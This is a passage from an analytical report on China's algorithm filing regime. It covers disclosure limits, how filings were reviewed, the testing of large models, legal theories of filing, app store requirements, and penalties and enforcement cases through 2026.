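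Sheehan and Du note that a model card is a single document written for both experts and ordinary readers, whereas the filing system had separate versions for the government and the public. A model card can also help readers judge whether a model is biased, a judgement the Chinese government kept for itself.

The main argument for short entries is that they protect trade secrets. Liu recognizes that companies see their algorithms as a core competitive advantage and will not disclose them in full, even when they have to file. Their legal position has since become stronger. In *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations*, Cheng Yu (2026) reported for the state newspaper China Daily that new rules from the national market regulator took effect on 1 June 2026. The rules expressly include data, algorithms, computer programs and code among the technical information that can be a trade secret,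 though not every algorithm qualifies automatically.

These rules cannot explain why the first entries were brief, because companies wrote those four years earlier. They do give companies another reason to be brief, since published information is no longer secret. Publishing more detail could also make manipulation easier. Article 14 bans fake likes, comments and reshares, but if Weibo published its exact weights, anyone willing to break that rule would know which kind of engagement to fake.

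Both arguments are good reasons to withhold a coefficient or the details of a model, but much weaker reasons not to tell readers that editors can change a list or how often a moderation algorithm makes mistakes. Knowing that Weibo employs editors would hardly help a competitor copy its ranking.

Liu proposes a compromise in which the authorities would list the information that companies need not publish, including state secrets, commercial secrets and private data, and set disclosure requirements for everything else according to risk. Providers of generative AI that is likely to infringe people's rights would have to disclose more. The public would also get a channel for reporting problems with filed algorithms.

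Liu would let companies use algorithms they developed themselves without filing or disclosing them, as long as the algorithms can be explained. This exemption conflicts with the rest of the proposal. Most large platforms build their own recommendation systems, and if they could convince the authorities that these systems can be explained, the exemption might hide from the public many of the algorithms that people most want to understand.

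## How were filings reviewed, and what did acceptance mean?

Article 25 of the 2022 Provisions gives incomplete materials as the only ground for refusing a filing. The national or provincial office has 30 working days either to accept the filing, issue a number and publish it, or to refuse and explain why. The article sets no standard for the algorithm itself, so, read literally, it would require the office to accept a filing for a harmful algorithm if the materials were complete.

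### Who handled a filing, and how long it took

Article 25 does not divide the review work between the national and provincial offices, and no known official guide does. In its guide, the Guangzhou bureau mentions a review of each company's registration but does not say which office carried it out.

The best official evidence of the provincial role is a notice the CAC sent to the provincial offices in April 2022, translated in DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022). The notice started a campaign, which ran until early December, and required officials to explain to companies which of them had to file, what to submit and where to ask questions, and to urge them to file promptly. The provincial offices may also have checked filings before the CAC saw them, as they do for large models, but no official source confirms this.

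解 and 赵 wrote in August 2023 that filings usually took two to three months and that officials often asked companies to correct their materials. Article 25 does not specify whether a corrected filing starts a new 30-day period. If so, one resubmission could explain the whole delay without any office missing its deadline. The CAC published accepted filings in batches, usually two to three months apart, so companies then had to wait for the next public list. By that August, so many applications had accumulated that the next list was late.

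This estimate reflects one law firm's experience in the system's second year, and the CAC is not known to have published an average. Sabio, a filing agent, says foreign-invested companies can find approval challenging. Sabio has a reason to emphasize the difficulty because it sells help with filings, and Chinese law firms' accounts of the process do not mention a separate hurdle for foreign investors.

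### Was it only a check for completeness?

Liu describes the review as formal, meaning that officials examined the paperwork, not the algorithm. The wording of Article 25 supports this, as does Article 33, under which the authorities cancel a filing they have already accepted if it contained false material.

The number of filings also makes a thorough examination of each one unlikely. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, Wang Yuwei and Yang Xinru of the law firm Guantao counted 448 algorithms on the recommendation lists and 1,919 on the deep synthesis lists published up to August 2024. The CAC published the first deep synthesis list, with only 41 algorithms, in June 2023, and averaged about 140 a month through August 2024. The number of officials who reviewed them is not public.

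The main evidence that officials did more than check filings for completeness is that they requested corrections. The Chinese term that 解 and 赵 use, 补正, covers both adding missing material and correcting existing material, so it could describe either kind of review. But 解 and 赵 also describe the responsibility statement and the self-assessment report as fairly substantive documents, so checking them for completeness could involve reading their content. For example, an official could return a report as incomplete because it lacked an emergency plan. No correction requests are publicly available, so it is unclear whether any company had to change its algorithm or only its description.

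*生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an academic article on filing for generative AI, criticizes the authorities for not fully carrying out their filing duties. It proposes confirming their duty to receive materials and review procedure, clarifying how they tell companies what to correct, and improving the review standards for different categories of algorithm.

Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which ByteDance's staff resorted to metaphors and simple wording to explain themselves to CAC officials. They take this as a sign that the CAC may lack the expertise to understand what companies file. They do not date the meeting or connect it to a particular filing. If it was part of a review, officials wanted more explanation than the forms gave them but were poorly equipped to check it.

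Article 28 separately gives the CAC and other agencies the power to carry out their own security assessments of algorithms, suggest corrections and set deadlines for them. The 2022 campaign also treated getting companies to file as a separate task from sending joint teams to inspect some companies on site and check their algorithms' compliance and security.

A later campaign, run by four agencies from November 2024 to February 2025, went into more detail. It targeted repetitive feeds, manipulated trending lists, algorithms that harmed gig workers, and unfair price differences between customers. Cai Ming, also of Guantao, describes its checklist in *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*. For repetitive feeds, the checklist covered how users select their interests, how platforms manage the tags attached to them, and whether measures against addiction work.

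Yicai's *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* reports visible effects of this campaign. By the following May, Douyin had a new tool that let users review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, and Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, had added an "Explore More" button. No filing review is known to have led to a similar change. The review was probably a document check, sometimes a demanding one, while officials used inspections to change how algorithms behaved.

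### How the review of large models differs

Regulators test large generative models as part of their review. According to the Guangzhou bureau, a company gets a form from its provincial office, evaluates its own model, and submits the results with test accounts. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model's security. If the model fails, the company must revise its documents or adjust the model and resubmit. If it passes, the provincial office sends the case to the CAC, which conducts its own document and technical reviews. A company that fails at this stage must start over.

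An app that only calls a model that has already passed needs just the lighter registration with a local office, without a security assessment report. But a company that substantially retrains the model may need a full model filing. Zhu Kai and Lü Pinyi of the law firm Jincheng Tongda explain in *企业AI备案了吗？* (2026) that no public rule sets how much retraining requires one. They suggest considering whether the model's weights or abilities have changed and whether the company controls the result independently.

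An algorithm filing number is therefore no evidence that a model has passed these tests. Youku, for example, has an algorithm number for a feature built on a large language model. That number shows that the authorities accepted Youku's description of the algorithm. A user would need the underlying model's own filing number to find out whether it passed the tests.

### Four views of what a filing is

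Chinese legal scholars disagree about what kind of official act a filing is. Liu reviews four answers:

- **Licence.** The company submits information, the authority confirms it, and an algorithm without a filing may not enter the market. On this view, filing is a licence in everything but name.
- **Official confirmation.** Filing does not directly change the company's rights or duties, but the state publicly recognizes that the company has met the requirements. Users and other companies can then rely on that recognition.
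- **Notification.** The company gives the government information for future policy and enforcement. If the materials meet the requirements, the authority has to accept them, and the company remains responsible for any harm its algorithm causes.
- **Factual act.** In administrative law, this is something an authority does that is not meant to have legal effects of its own, such as keeping records. The authority collects and stores the information, and may use it later when deciding whether to punish a company.

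Liu prefers the last view because the test should, in Liu's opinion, be whether an act directly produces legal effects. Liu argues that filing is not a licence because its purpose is to collect information and make algorithms more transparent, and because requiring approval before launch would hold back technology. Liu also argues that it is not a confirmation, because officials check only the form of the documents and the state therefore has not vouched for anything. Liu considers "notification" too narrow a label because filing also helps officials trace problems and lets the public scrutinize algorithms.

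The argument that filing was not a confirmation is persuasive if the review was formal. The argument that it was not a licence is weaker, since a rule can create a licence even if licences are bad for innovation. The difference between a notification and a factual act is small, because under both views the company gives information without gaining permission or shedding responsibility. Article 33 fits poorly with Liu's view because it uses cancellation of a filing as a sanction. Cancelling a mere record would do a company little harm beyond leaving it once again without a filing that the law requires.

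Liu then proposes strict review and "hard approval" (硬性批准) before launch, to keep harmful algorithms from reaching the public. By Liu's own test, this would turn filing into a licence and create the same barrier to new technology that Liu objects to. Liu cites the deadlines in Articles 24 and 25 in support, but Article 24 lets providers file up to ten working days after the service starts.

### Filing before or after launch

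If a company files on the last permitted day and the office uses its full 30 working days, the service can legally run for about eight weeks before it has a number. But lawyers often treat filing as something to finish before launch. Zhong Lun calls it a step developers cannot miss if they want to bring AI products to market. *AI企业出海（二）* (2026), a Han Kun guide for AI companies seeking investment, describes business qualifications in general as the threshold for entering the market and lists algorithm filing among the compliance requirements investors look at. 解 and 赵 expected customers in finance, telecommunications and healthcare to demand algorithm filing from their suppliers.

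The lawyers Wang and Yang found in 2024 that the app stores run by Huawei, OPPO, Tencent, vivo and Xiaomi accepted deep synthesis and generative AI apps only after their algorithm filings were complete. The stores did not yet require this of apps using other types of algorithm, though Wang and Yang thought they might later. A news app could therefore launch with a personalized feed and file afterwards, as Article 24 allows, but the maker of an AI dubbing app might have to wait months for a filing number before these stores would list it.

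Apple's early actions are harder to interpret. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store, which Wang and Yang identify as Apple's, removed nearly 100 apps related to ChatGPT. The store's explanation, as quoted by 解 and 赵, referred to the deep synthesis rules and to missing permits, including one from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but not to algorithm filing. Wang and Yang mention missing algorithm filings only as a possible reason.

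The newest app store checks focus on generative AI. Huawei's store added a special review of generative AI service filings and content labels in 2026, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). In November, Apple added a page where developers submit filing information for apps in mainland China that generate content or edit voices and faces, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Developers must provide this information when they submit a new app, and by 31 January 2027 for existing apps. TechNode does not specify which filing Apple means. An algorithm filing number may well count, since voice and face editing fall under deep synthesis. No major store is known to require one from an app that only recommends or ranks content.

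Filing could also bring in money. Wang and Yang cite a 2024 policy in Guangzhou's Haizhu district that offered companies completing an algorithm filing a one-off reward of up to 200,000 yuan, twice the maximum fine for not filing.

### Penalties and enforcement

The 2022 Provisions set these penalties, as translated by Toner and colleagues:

| Violation | First penalty | In grave cases |
|---|---|---|
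| Failing to file, update a filing or display the number (Article 31) | Warning or public criticism, with an order to correct the problem | Suspension of information updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Using false material or concealment to obtain a filing (Article 33) | Cancellation, with a warning or public criticism | Suspension of information updates and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan |
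| Closing a service without cancelling its filing (Article 33) | Cancellation | No further penalty in this article |

Under Article 31, a provider that refuses to correct the problem faces the same penalties as in a grave case. The fine would be minor for a large platform, but a suspension of updates could stop a news or video app from showing anything new. Other laws can impose different penalties, and Article 32 leaves failures to carry out a security assessment to other laws and rules.

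It is unclear how often officials have used these penalties for missing algorithm filings. In 2025, local offices summoned representatives of 5,811 websites and platforms, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators, according to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of violations, from illegal content to data breaches, so they can't be used to estimate the number of filing cases.

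The enforcement campaign that began in April 2026 targeted the filing of large models rather than algorithms. Its first phase also covered weak content moderation, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated content. Xinhua reported that by early July officials had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents, but it did not break the figure down by violation. Zhu and Lü describe an unnamed company that added a chatbot to its product using a model that had already passed review. The company thought the model's filing was enough, but local officials told it to complete a filing or registration for its own application.

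In September 2026 the CAC published ten recent cases in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026), two of which concerned generative AI. A company in Sichuan ran a mini-app for AI chat and image generation without labelling the output or meeting the security assessment requirements, and officials ordered it to take the mini-app offline. A company in Jiangsu ran two websites that gave users access to several large models without a security assessment, and officials issued a warning and ordered it to correct the problem. Neither case cited a missing algorithm filing.

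The closest known case is from July 2024, when officials in Chongqing ordered the operators of several websites to stop offering generative AI without "security testing and filing" (安全测评备案). Wang and Yang suspected that missing algorithm filings were part of the problem, but the officials did not specify which filing they meant. There is no known published case from 2025 or 2026 of officials punishing a company solely for failing to file an algorithm. Local offices may have issued warnings without publicizing them, and companies that filed after a first order would not have faced a fine.
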